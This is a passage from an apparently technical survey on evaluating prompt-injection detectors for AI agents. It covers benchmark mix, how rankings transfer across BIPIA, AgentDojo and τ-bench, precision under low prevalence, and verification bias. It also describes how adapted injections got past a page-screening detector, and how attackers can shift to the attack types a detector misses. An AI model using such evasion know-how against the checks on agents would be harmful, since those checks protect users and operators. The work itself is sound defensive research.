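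If case mix mattered little, the best detector on one benchmark would usually be among the best on another. To test this, Liu measured the recall of the fifteen detectors and two prompted models at a 1% false-positive rate on three sets of attacks. The first set contains AgentDojo's attacks in its simulated tool outputs. For the second, Liu appended InjecAgent's attack instructions to product names in the shop simulated by τ-bench, which produced 584 injected outputs. The third contains 2,435 emails, tables and coding answers with attacks from the test half of BIPIA.

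| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard is the best on BIPIA and the third worst on AgentDojo. Anyone who chose a detector for an agent by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which misses nearly every AgentDojo attack when false alarms are kept to an acceptable rate.

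Liu compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a detector that beats another on BIPIA has about an even chance of also beating it on AgentDojo. The correlation is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with only fifteen detectors a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The rankings transfer poorly in these data, but one benchmark's ranking may still help predict another's.

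False alarms are more predictable. Detectors that flag many of AgentDojo's benign outputs at their default thresholds also tend to flag many of τ-bench's (correlation 0.67). A team could therefore learn something useful about false alarms from a simulated agent, even without realistic attacks.

With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, PIGuard's recall falls from 95.1% on BIPIA to 2.1% on AgentDojo, more because of the benign text than the attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 92.6% of BIPIA's injections and 73.1% of AgentDojo's, a much smaller drop, but it also flags 20% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, compared with 0.2% of BIPIA's. To reduce that 20% to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold so far that almost no injection exceeded it. This is spectrum bias in the controls, and it appears as low recall only because Liu fixed the false-positive rate.

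Training data explains much of the pattern. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in the training data that PIGuard's developers published, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. PIGuard had therefore learned from the same kinds of attack, in the same kinds of email and table, as those in Liu's main comparison. It had not memorised the attacks in that comparison, because none of the test-half attacks were in its training data. Adding the training-half attacks to the test would have raised its recall only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

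A second check tested whether training on an attack's wording helps a detector catch it in different surroundings. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording did not help. Liu also searched training sources for Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and found none of the benchmarks' attacks. Its developers had trained it on other injections planted in documents and tool responses.

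Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs. The evidence is strong for PIGuard but circumstantial for most of the other detectors, because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough to audit, and Liu's search for exact copies would miss paraphrases.

### Testing on sources left out of training

Developers can check a detector for this problem by holding out entire sources. They usually pool several datasets and test on a random part of the pool, so the training and test items come from the same sources. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, they instead train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

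In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared testing detectors on random splits with testing them on whole datasets left out of training. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets and included injections, harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and benign text. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. For the detector built on Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with left-out datasets. This means the chance that the detector ranks a random benign prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the area fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

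The likely reason is that a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly from features such as the formatting of an old business email or the style of a certain attack collection. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on a group of datasets that each contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, but none closed the gap.

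Agent skills show the same thing. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. Its best text classifier had a macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills, of 0.932 on a random split. It scored 0.916 when structurally similar malicious skills could not appear in both the training and test sets, so near-copies explain little of its success. On sources it had not seen in training, it scored only 0.665.

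On the new sources, the classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, a failure that measuring only recall would have missed. It had apparently learned to treat anything unfamiliar as malicious. This may be partly because one source provides nearly three-quarters of the benign skills, so the classifier has few benign examples to learn from when that source is left out.

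Neither result measures spectrum bias alone. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, leaving out a source changes the attacks, the benign text, the formatting and the labelling rules all at once. The drop shows how much a score depends on its source, but not which of these changes lowered the score.

### Adjusting recall to a target mix

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for differences in mix. To compare death rates in a town of retired people and a town of students, they calculate the rate for each age group and then average these rates using the same age distribution for both towns. This is called standardisation, and it works for recall too:

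target recall = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₖ × rₖ

Here r₁ is the detector's recall on the first type of attack, w₁ is that type's share of attacks in the target setting, and the shares add up to 1. Only the recalls come from the benchmark, so the estimate no longer depends on how many attacks of each type the authors planted.

Liu's results for the different groups of BIPIA attacks show how much this can matter. Task-relevant attacks try to change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in code. Active code attacks are one of two groups that target programming answers. Sheltron, a small trained detector, catches 87% of the task-relevant attacks and 16% of the active code attacks. The Qwen model that Liu prompted to act as a judge catches 1% and 61%. Suppose two agents each meet only these two kinds of attack, in different proportions:

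| Target mix | Sheltron | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% task-relevant, 20% active code | 72.8% | 13.0% |
| 10% task-relevant, 90% active code | 23.1% | 55.0% |

Sheltron is far better for the first agent and far worse for the second. The two detectors perform equally well when about 34% of the attacks are task-relevant. An overall score on BIPIA couldn't show this, because the winner would depend on BIPIA's own mix of attacks. The judge's 1% may also be due more to its instructions than to the model, since Liu had asked it to look for unrequested actions and tried only one prompt.

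The false-positive rate can be standardised over kinds of benign text in the same way. For an agent whose inputs are 50% web pages, 30% emails and 20% tool records like AgentDojo's, ProtectAI v2's rates of 0.5%, 1.2% and 30.1% give a weighted average of 6.6%, nearly all of it from the tool records.

Both corrections depend on the threshold. Liu measured the group recalls above at thresholds that gave 1% false positives on BIPIA's benign text. An agent that reads different text needs a different threshold to keep false positives at 1%, which changes every recall in the formula. The tester therefore has to standardise the false-positive rate first, then choose the threshold, and then measure recall by type at that threshold.

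Standardisation also makes the result less precise when an attack type is common in the target setting but rare in the benchmark. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a benchmark's 490 attacks of one type and half of its 10 attacks of another. Its raw recall is 89.2%. If the second type makes up 60% of attacks in the target setting, the standardised recall is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 85%. The raw figure is more precise, but it estimates recall for the benchmark's mix of attacks rather than the target setting's.

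An attack type that is absent from the benchmark can't be reweighted, because there is no recall to multiply by its share. Leaving it out and scaling up the other shares means assuming that the detector catches it as often as the rest. Liu's results make that a poor assumption. BIPIA's task-irrelevant attacks ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA, the best detector in that comparison caught 39% of them and the others caught at most 20%. Without evidence about the missing type, we can only bound overall recall. If the missing type makes up 30% of attacks and the detector catches 85% of the others, overall recall is between 59.5% and 89.5%.

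Less obviously, the formula also assumes that recall within each type is the same in the benchmark and in use, and the Markdown results show that format alone can change it. One remedy is to define narrower types that also take account of an attack's location and format, but this leaves fewer test pairs for each type. BrowseSafe++ has 24 attack types, 18 locations and 6 goals, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Chen and colleagues observed 614 of these among the production injections, and even if the test pairs were spread evenly over those 614, each would have only about 15. So a tester has to settle for a few types that make a large difference to recall.

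The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of types. A hypothetical detector that catches 40% of attempts to extract data and 95% of all other attacks would have a recall of about 95% with weights from Khodayari and colleagues' web collection, but about 85% with weights from BrowseSafe++. An operator whose agent handles medical records might reasonably ignore both figures and look only at the 40% recall on data extraction.

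### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can test their text against a detector and revise it, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because a hospital has bought a new scanner. The mix of attacks may therefore depend on which detector people use, but standardisation treats the target mix as fixed.

Chen and colleagues ran seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++, each with an injection. The unmodified injections achieved their goal on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After the researchers adapted the injections to each agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rates ranged from 30.66% to 95.41%.

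Those agents had no separate detector, but the researchers repeated the test on one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening every page. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but it lowered the success rate of adapted attacks only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Almost all of the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had let through. Its recall on the original injections was accurate but gave almost no indication of how well it would block attacks from someone determined to get past it.

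Recall on found attacks is still useful. Adapting an attack takes effort, and most people who put injections on web pages do not seem to make any. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. Google's researchers also found little sophistication. For an operator who wants to know how many of this month's attacks a detector would stop, a representative sample is the right test set.

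Most attacks found outside benchmarks would have failed even without a detector. If 96% or more of found injections don't achieve their goal, then recall on them mainly measures how well a detector catches harmless attempts. The few that would have worked may be easier or harder to detect than the rest, and only a very large sample would contain many of them.

A detector's lowest recall on any attack type does not depend on the mix of types. If attackers learn which types a detector misses and switch to those, its recall will fall towards that lowest figure, which on BIPIA is at most 16% for Sheltron and 1% for the Qwen judge. Recall could fall even lower, because attackers can invent types that no one thought to test.

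Chen and colleagues recorded when each production injection appeared, so a developer can train a detector on attacks from before a certain date and test it on later ones. This test measures how well the detector copes with ordinary change, but not how well it will work once attackers start working against it specifically, because none of the collected attacks was written with that detector in mind. A representative sample of today's attacks is therefore still an incomplete target, though a better one than a set of planted attacks.

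## Why precision depends on how many attacks were planted

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 benign outputs, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign outputs. With 10 planted attacks, the detector catches 9 and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 47%. With 1,000 planted attacks of the same kinds, it catches 900 and still raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 98.9%. Even with perfect labels and a realistic mix of attacks, precision depends partly on how many attacks the benchmark's designers chose to plant.

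### Calculating precision from prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N items, πN contain an injection, and the detector flags r of those. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags f of those. Dividing the flagged injections by everything flagged gives Bayes' rule:

precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

The same rule is easier to use as odds:

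precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The detector contributes only the ratio r / f, which is 90 in this example. Here is what happens when it screens a million items at three prevalences:

| Prevalence | Injections caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 8 per million | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

The last prevalence comes from the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues. That figure is a lower bound for public web pages and may be far too low for an inbox, where an attacker can write directly to a chosen target. At the 1% prevalence found among the hireEZ résumés, this detector's precision would be 48%.

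Ignoring prevalence when interpreting a test result is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on the fallacy. It also credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that summaries based on precision change with prevalence, while those based on the ROC curve do not.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. A precision of 8.3% means 11 false alarms for every injection caught, which may be acceptable if a successful attack does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. But most injections would fail even if the detector missed them. If only 4% would have succeeded, a successful attack would have to do about 280 times as much harm as a false alarm.

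### What benchmarks report

Published evaluations rarely account for prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that something has gone wrong. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous records, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

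The *Prompt Injection Detection* page in OpenAI's guardrails documentation describes a test on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, 500 of them positive. The guardrail uses a language model to check whether each tool call and tool output fits the user's request, so its positives include any unrelated or harmful action, such as fetching bank accounts when the user wanted to schedule a meeting. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, precision is 1.000 at a recall of 95%.

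A precision of 1.000 means the detector raised no false alarms on the 500 negative conversations. But a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of raising none. If the true rate were that high, precision would be only 14% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The test rules out a detector that raises many false alarms, but 500 negative conversations are too few to show whether most alerts would be real when attacks are rare.

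Shire and Kim recalculated the precision of their fine-tuned DeBERTa detector for lower injection rates. The detector has an F1 score above 0.98 on the main test set, but its precision would be 89% if 10% of prompts were injections and 7% if 0.1% were. By the same formula, it would be 43% if 1% were.

Because F1 includes precision, it also changes with prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that two classifiers can swap places on F1 when only the prevalence changes. This would happen to two of the models in BrowseSafe++, where half of the pages contain an attack. On HTML pages, Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.92 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.87 for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra catches more injections but also flags more benign pages. Below a prevalence of about 31%, the additional false alarms would outweigh the additional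 detections, and Opus would have the higher F1. At 1%, the scores would be 0.12 for Astra and 0.28 for Opus.

### The case for very low false-positive rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) argues that a usable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate because benign inputs far outnumber injections. This requirement is strictest for a company that screens everything sent to its model. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, which almost never contains an injection because users have little reason to attack themselves.

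Their benchmark therefore includes chat messages as well as text from applications, and they measured recall at false-positive rates down to 0.05%. The last column of this table shows what the results for their best detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, would mean at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
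| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of 20 halves recall but raises precision from 9% to 49%. Improving recall alone would barely raise precision. Even a detector that caught every injection would have a precision of only 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to this trade-off. In Jacob and colleagues' comparison, Meta's first Prompt Guard had a larger area than a detector called InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but caught fewer injections at a 1% false-positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). Abbasi and colleagues ran one monitoring prompt on two language models, using recorded AgentDojo sessions. The areas were almost equal, at 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but under the monitor's standard decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the Claude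 version 3.8%. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

The PromptShield scores are now mainly of historical interest because later detectors are much better. Liu found that the first Prompt Guard caught only 9.5% of injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, while Horizon-Labs caught 82.2%. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 outputs from a run without attacks.

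*PromptArmor* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.56% and a false-negative rate of 0.13% with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.07% and 0.23% with GPT-4. If 1 in 1,000 inputs contained an injection, precision would be 15% with GPT-4.1 and 59% with GPT-4. But the near-perfect recall doesn't hold everywhere, since the same method caught only 7% of the injected résumés in the hireEZ study.

At this prevalence, even the best detectors would raise mostly false alarms on the real web pages in BrowseSafe++. With the pages in HTML form, precision would be about 7% for BrowseSafe-Guard and 0.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

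### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may read dozens of tool outputs during one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in n outputs would be:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms would interrupt 10% of tasks with 10 outputs, 39% of tasks with 50 and 63% of tasks with 100. Interrupting no more than 5% of tasks with 50 outputs would require a rate of about 0.1%.

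Real outputs aren't independent. Tasks that use the same tools produce records in the same format, and a detector that reacts to that format will flag those records repeatedly. False alarms therefore cluster in some tasks and don't occur in others.

Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs, using all 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and blocked 59.8% of the tasks. (Its false-positive rate of 20% in the earlier comparison covered only the outputs that the planted attacks left unchanged.) The tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, and the third column shows how many would be blocked if each had exactly that number and false alarms were independent:

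| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked if independent | Tasks actually blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |

Some of the difference between the last two columns is due to variation in task length, which lowers the expected share of blocked tasks even if false alarms are independent. But Prompt Guard 1 flags more outputs than ProtectAI v2 and blocks far fewer tasks. Length alone can't explain this because all three detectors screened the same tasks, so Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks.

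Unless we assume that false alarms are independent, we can only bound the share of tasks they block. If every task has n outputs and the false alarm rate per output is f, the share is at least f, when the false alarms are concentrated in as few tasks as possible, and at most n × f, when no task has more than one. For a 1% rate and 50 outputs, the share is between 1% and 50%. Running whole tasks and counting how many the detector interrupts, as Liu did, is much better, although with 97 tasks PIGuard's figure is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

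### Recalculating precision for another setting

Anyone who knows a detector's recall and false-positive rate can recalculate its precision for any prevalence. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against a range of prevalences instead of reporting a single number. All the quantities must use the same unit, so a false-positive rate per tool output needs a prevalence per tool output, not per task.

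Some evaluators instead discard attacks from the test set until the share of attacks matches that in deployment. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because the formula makes it unnecessary and a smaller sample gives larger errors. Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks in an earlier version of their study. Their confidence interval for one detector's average precision at a 2% attack rate was about two and a half times as wide as when they kept all the attacks and reweighted them.

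When the false-positive rate is very low, uncertainty about it can overwhelm everything else. Suppose a detector catches 450 of 500 injections and flags one of 1,000 benign outputs. Its measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The table shows the precision at the measured rate and at each end of the interval:

| Prevalence | If the rate is 0.56% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.0025% |
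|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 47% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 8% | 78% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, precision could be anywhere from 14% to 97%. Recall is also uncertain, with an interval from about 87% to 93%, but this changes precision by less than two points.

Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the interval for precision is no wider than the larger of the relative errors in recall and the false-positive rate. Reducing the relative error in the false-positive rate to 20% takes about 100 false alarms, which limits the interval for precision to about 20 percentage points. For a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, that means testing about 100,000 benign outputs. The outputs also have to be truly benign, since a few dozen unlabelled injections could account for a large share of those 100 alarms.

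Many tests are far smaller. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 benign queries to set its thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. One flagged query out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

These intervals cover only sampling error, and the formula assumes the detector's false-positive rate will be the same in its new setting. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, a simple classifier based on the tools an agent called and how it behaved, flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of benign sessions chosen to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. Switching from ordinary to difficult sessions lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate to less than a third of its value.

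Differences between kinds of text can be much larger. Neither version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged more than 0.6% of the clean tool outputs in Liu's tests. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of the benign inputs for résumé screening and 95% for email summaries. This may be because it processes long text in pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long document gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. A precision calculated from its results on short tool outputs would be badly wrong for an agent that processes long documents, even if the prevalence were known exactly.

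## Checking only what was flagged, and how to correct for it

Recalculating precision for a new setting requires a trustworthy recall and false-positive rate. Real traffic has no record of which items contain injections, so evaluators have to check items one by one to measure these rates. Checking is slow, and they usually spend the time on items that a detector has flagged. The studies of web pages and browser traffic likewise confirmed injections only among pages that a phrase search or a classifier had picked out.

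Checking only flagged items gives a good estimate of precision but doesn't count what the detector missed, so it can make the detector look better than it is. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a language model that labelled job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so anyone who read only those postings would have trusted it. But in the groups of postings most likely to be remote, up to 26% of those without the label were remote.

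### How selective checking changes the scores

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans then have a biopsy, the reference standard, but few of the others do.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
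| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It correctly identified 35 of the 60 patients without cancer as cancer-free, a specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) of 58%. Both figures are wrong because doctors biopsied 75% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of the others. The figures therefore leave out most of the cancers the scan missed, which raises sensitivity, and most of the patients it correctly identified as cancer-free, which lowers specificity.

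In the extreme case, reviewers check only the items that an injection detector flagged. Every injection they find is then one the detector caught, and every benign item they find is a false alarm, so measured recall is 100% and measured specificity is 0%, however good or bad the detector is.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the checked items in each group to estimate how many injections the whole group contains. Suppose a detector flags n₁ items and passes n₀. Reviewers check some of each and find injections in a fraction p₁ of the flagged items they check and a fraction p₀ of the unflagged ones. If the checked items are typical of their groups, there are about n₁ × p₁ injections among all the flagged items and n₀ × p₀ among all the unflagged ones, so:

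recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

specificity = n₀(1 − p₀) / (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁))

In the scan example, p₁ is 50/75 and p₀ is 5/40, which gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. The scan therefore misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

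Precision is p₁, so it needs no correction as long as the checked flagged items are typical. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated studies of algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers in the simulations read every flagged record but only some of the others. Without a correction, sensitivity was 13 percentage points too high on average and specificity 38 points too low, while precision was exact.

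Inverse-probability weighting does the same job by giving each checked item a weight of one divided by its chance of being checked. A biopsied patient with an abnormal scan counts as 100/75, or 1.33 patients, and one with a normal scan counts as 400/40, or 10. The 50 detected cancers then count as 67 and the 5 missed ones as 50, which again gives a sensitivity of 57%. In general:

recall = total weight of checked injections that the detector flagged / total weight of all checked injections

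The two methods are identical here, but weighting is more convenient when some items are more likely to be checked than others, for instance depending on which tool produced the output.

Both methods assume that whether an item is checked depends only on recorded information, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". Reviewers may favour flagged items, long items or items from a certain tool, provided the evaluators record these facts and use them in the correction. But among items with the same recorded facts, injections and benign items must be equally likely to be checked. Both methods also assume that every reviewer's verdict is correct.

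*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to a heart scan that 2,688 patients had. Only 471 of them then had an angiogram, the invasive test that settles whether an artery is blocked. That group consisted of 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. The correction lowers sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. Adjusting for age as well gives a sensitivity of 84.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the 81.9% figure is wide, from 68% to 93%, because the estimate of missed disease is based on only five patients.

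With several detectors, the same correction applies to each combination of results. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, extended it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 participants had three screening tests. Only one of the 221 who tested negative on all three had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction therefore applies his result to the other 220, although doctors chose him because he looked different from them. Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference standard to a random share of people who test negative.

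### An audit of skill scanners

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked both flagged and unflagged items when they audited the scanners on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for an AI agent called OpenClaw. The registry uses three scanners, which are one based on a language model, one that analyses a skill's files without running them (static analysis), and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines. They are similar to injection detectors because a skill consists mainly of instructions that a stranger has written for an agent to follow, but they look for any kind of danger, not only injections.

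In June 2026, 61,990 skills had a usable result from all three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files the scanners had seen. They could match these to an archived copy for only 276 skills, of which 122 had at least one flag and 154 had none.

Xiong and Zhang divided the flagged skills into seven groups by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones into three groups by how many sensitive capabilities, such as running shell commands, their text appeared to use. From these groups they drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills at random. Two annotators, who couldn't see the scanners' results, judged each skill separately and then settled their disagreements. They judged 69 of the 180 worth flagging. Xiong and Zhang then weighted each sampled skill by the number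 of skills it represented in the pool of 276.

Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, annotators judged 24.16% by weight to be worth flagging, meaning that they raised a definite concern that warrants human review. The concern could involve privacy or money as well as an attack, so this percentage is not the share that is malicious. The scanners' flags are broad too, since the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. A stricter standard could change both the number of missed skills and the recalls considerably.

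The published rates are enough to calculate what Xiong and Zhang would have found if they had checked only flagged skills. A scanner's precision, recall and specificity together imply how many of the 276 skills were worth flagging, and the result is about 107 for all three scanners. About 37 of these were among the 154 skills with no flag (24.16% of 154). The 122 flagged skills therefore included about 70 worth flagging and 52 harmless ones. The language-model scanner caught about 65.4 of the 107 (weighted counts need not be whole numbers), a recall of 61%. If the annotators had checked only flagged skills, its recall would have been 65.4 out of 69.9, or 94%.

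The same calculation for each scanner gives:

| Scanner | Recall as published | Recall from flagged skills only | Specificity as published | Specificity from flagged skills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 94% | 81% | 39% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 33% | 95% | 85% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 38% | 85% | 50% |

Each scanner's precision would have stayed the same, because every skill a scanner flags is in the flagged group. But a registry that reviewed only flagged skills would have estimated that its best scanner missed 6% of problem skills, when it actually missed 39%.

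Weighting made little difference to the overall share of skills worth flagging, which was 38% unweighted (69 of 180) and 39% weighted, because Xiong and Zhang sampled flagged and unflagged skills at almost the same rate (66% and 65%). Including unflagged skills was what protected the audit from verification bias. Its main weakness is that it drew from a pool of skills whose files still matched an archive from March, and these may not be typical of a registry that nearly doubled in size between March and June. The 95% interval for the language-model scanner's recall, 53% to 70%, covers only the sampling from that pool.

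### Comparing detectors by relative recall

Checking only flagged skills would have inflated every scanner's recall by the same factor, 107/70, or about 1.53. The language-model scanner's recall is 2.8 times the static scanner's in either column of the table. When detectors screen the same items, their recalls have the same denominator, the unknown total number of injections, and it cancels out:

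recall of A / recall of B = confirmed injections flagged by A / confirmed injections flagged by B

The ratio of false-positive rates can still be calculated for the same reason. Clinical researchers use these ratios when they can't justify an invasive examination for people who test negative. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports them for three cervical screening tests. It also reports absolute sensitivities, on the assumption that a woman who tests negative on all three has almost no chance of having the disease. That assumption is risky for skill scanners, because almost a quarter of the skills that passed all three scanners in the OpenClaw audit were worth flagging.

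The ratio of two detectors' recalls lets us choose between them, but not decide whether either is good enough. For example, a ratio of about 2.8 could come from recalls of 94% and 33% or 61% and 22%.

The ratio is also reliable only if reviewers check everything that each detector flags, or a correctly weighted random sample of it. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* gives an example in which everyone above the threshold on the first test had the follow-up examination, but only some of those above the threshold on the second test did. The study counted only 23 of the 43 cases that the second test had caught, and the worse test appeared better. The same error could occur if a team reviewed the flags from two detectors, then lowered one detector's threshold and compared them again without reviewing the additional flags.

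Running two detectors on all traffic may cost too much. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* derives a formula for the ratio of test A's sensitivity to test B's in trials where some people never take the second test. It divides the share of B's confirmed cases that A also flags by the share of A's confirmed cases that B also flags. An operator could apply this by sending a random half of the traffic to each detector and running the other detector only on items the first one flagged.

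### Why planted-only data defeat the correction

The Begg–Greenes correction needs some checks of ordinary items to start from, and a planted-only benchmark has none.

Applying the formula to such data gives an absurd result. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs, the detector flagged 552: 475 planted injections, 30 unplanted ones and 47 benign outputs. Only the 500 planted attacks have an established status, and all of them are injections, so p₁ and p₀ are both 100%. The formula then counts all 10,000 outputs as injections and gives a recall of 552/10,000, or 5.5%.

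The formula fails because it assumes that checking doesn't depend on an item's true status. These benchmarks violate that assumption as strongly as possible, since an item's status is known only if it is a planted injection. Weighting can't help either, because an unplanted injection has no chance of entering the checked group.

### Estimating unplanted attacks from planted ones

The alternative to checking is to assume that planted attacks are a random sample of all attacks, as Jain and colleagues' correction does. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls this assumption "selected completely at random" and describes it as the basis of most positive-unlabelled learning.

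Even if the assumption holds, the number of unplanted attacks remains unknown. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that few items may carry a positive label either because positives are rare or because most positives are unlabeled. In the example, the detector flagged 77 outputs that the benchmark labels benign. If all 77 are false alarms, there may be no unplanted attacks. If all 77 are real attacks, there are about 81 unplanted attacks in total, because the detector would have missed about 5% of them, as it did with the planted ones. The data are consistent with either case, and with any mix of false alarms and real attacks.

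Reading the 77 flagged outputs narrows this down. The reviewers find 30 injections, and the estimate becomes:

unplanted attacks ≈ unplanted attacks found × planted attacks / planted attacks found = 30 × 500 / 475 ≈ 32

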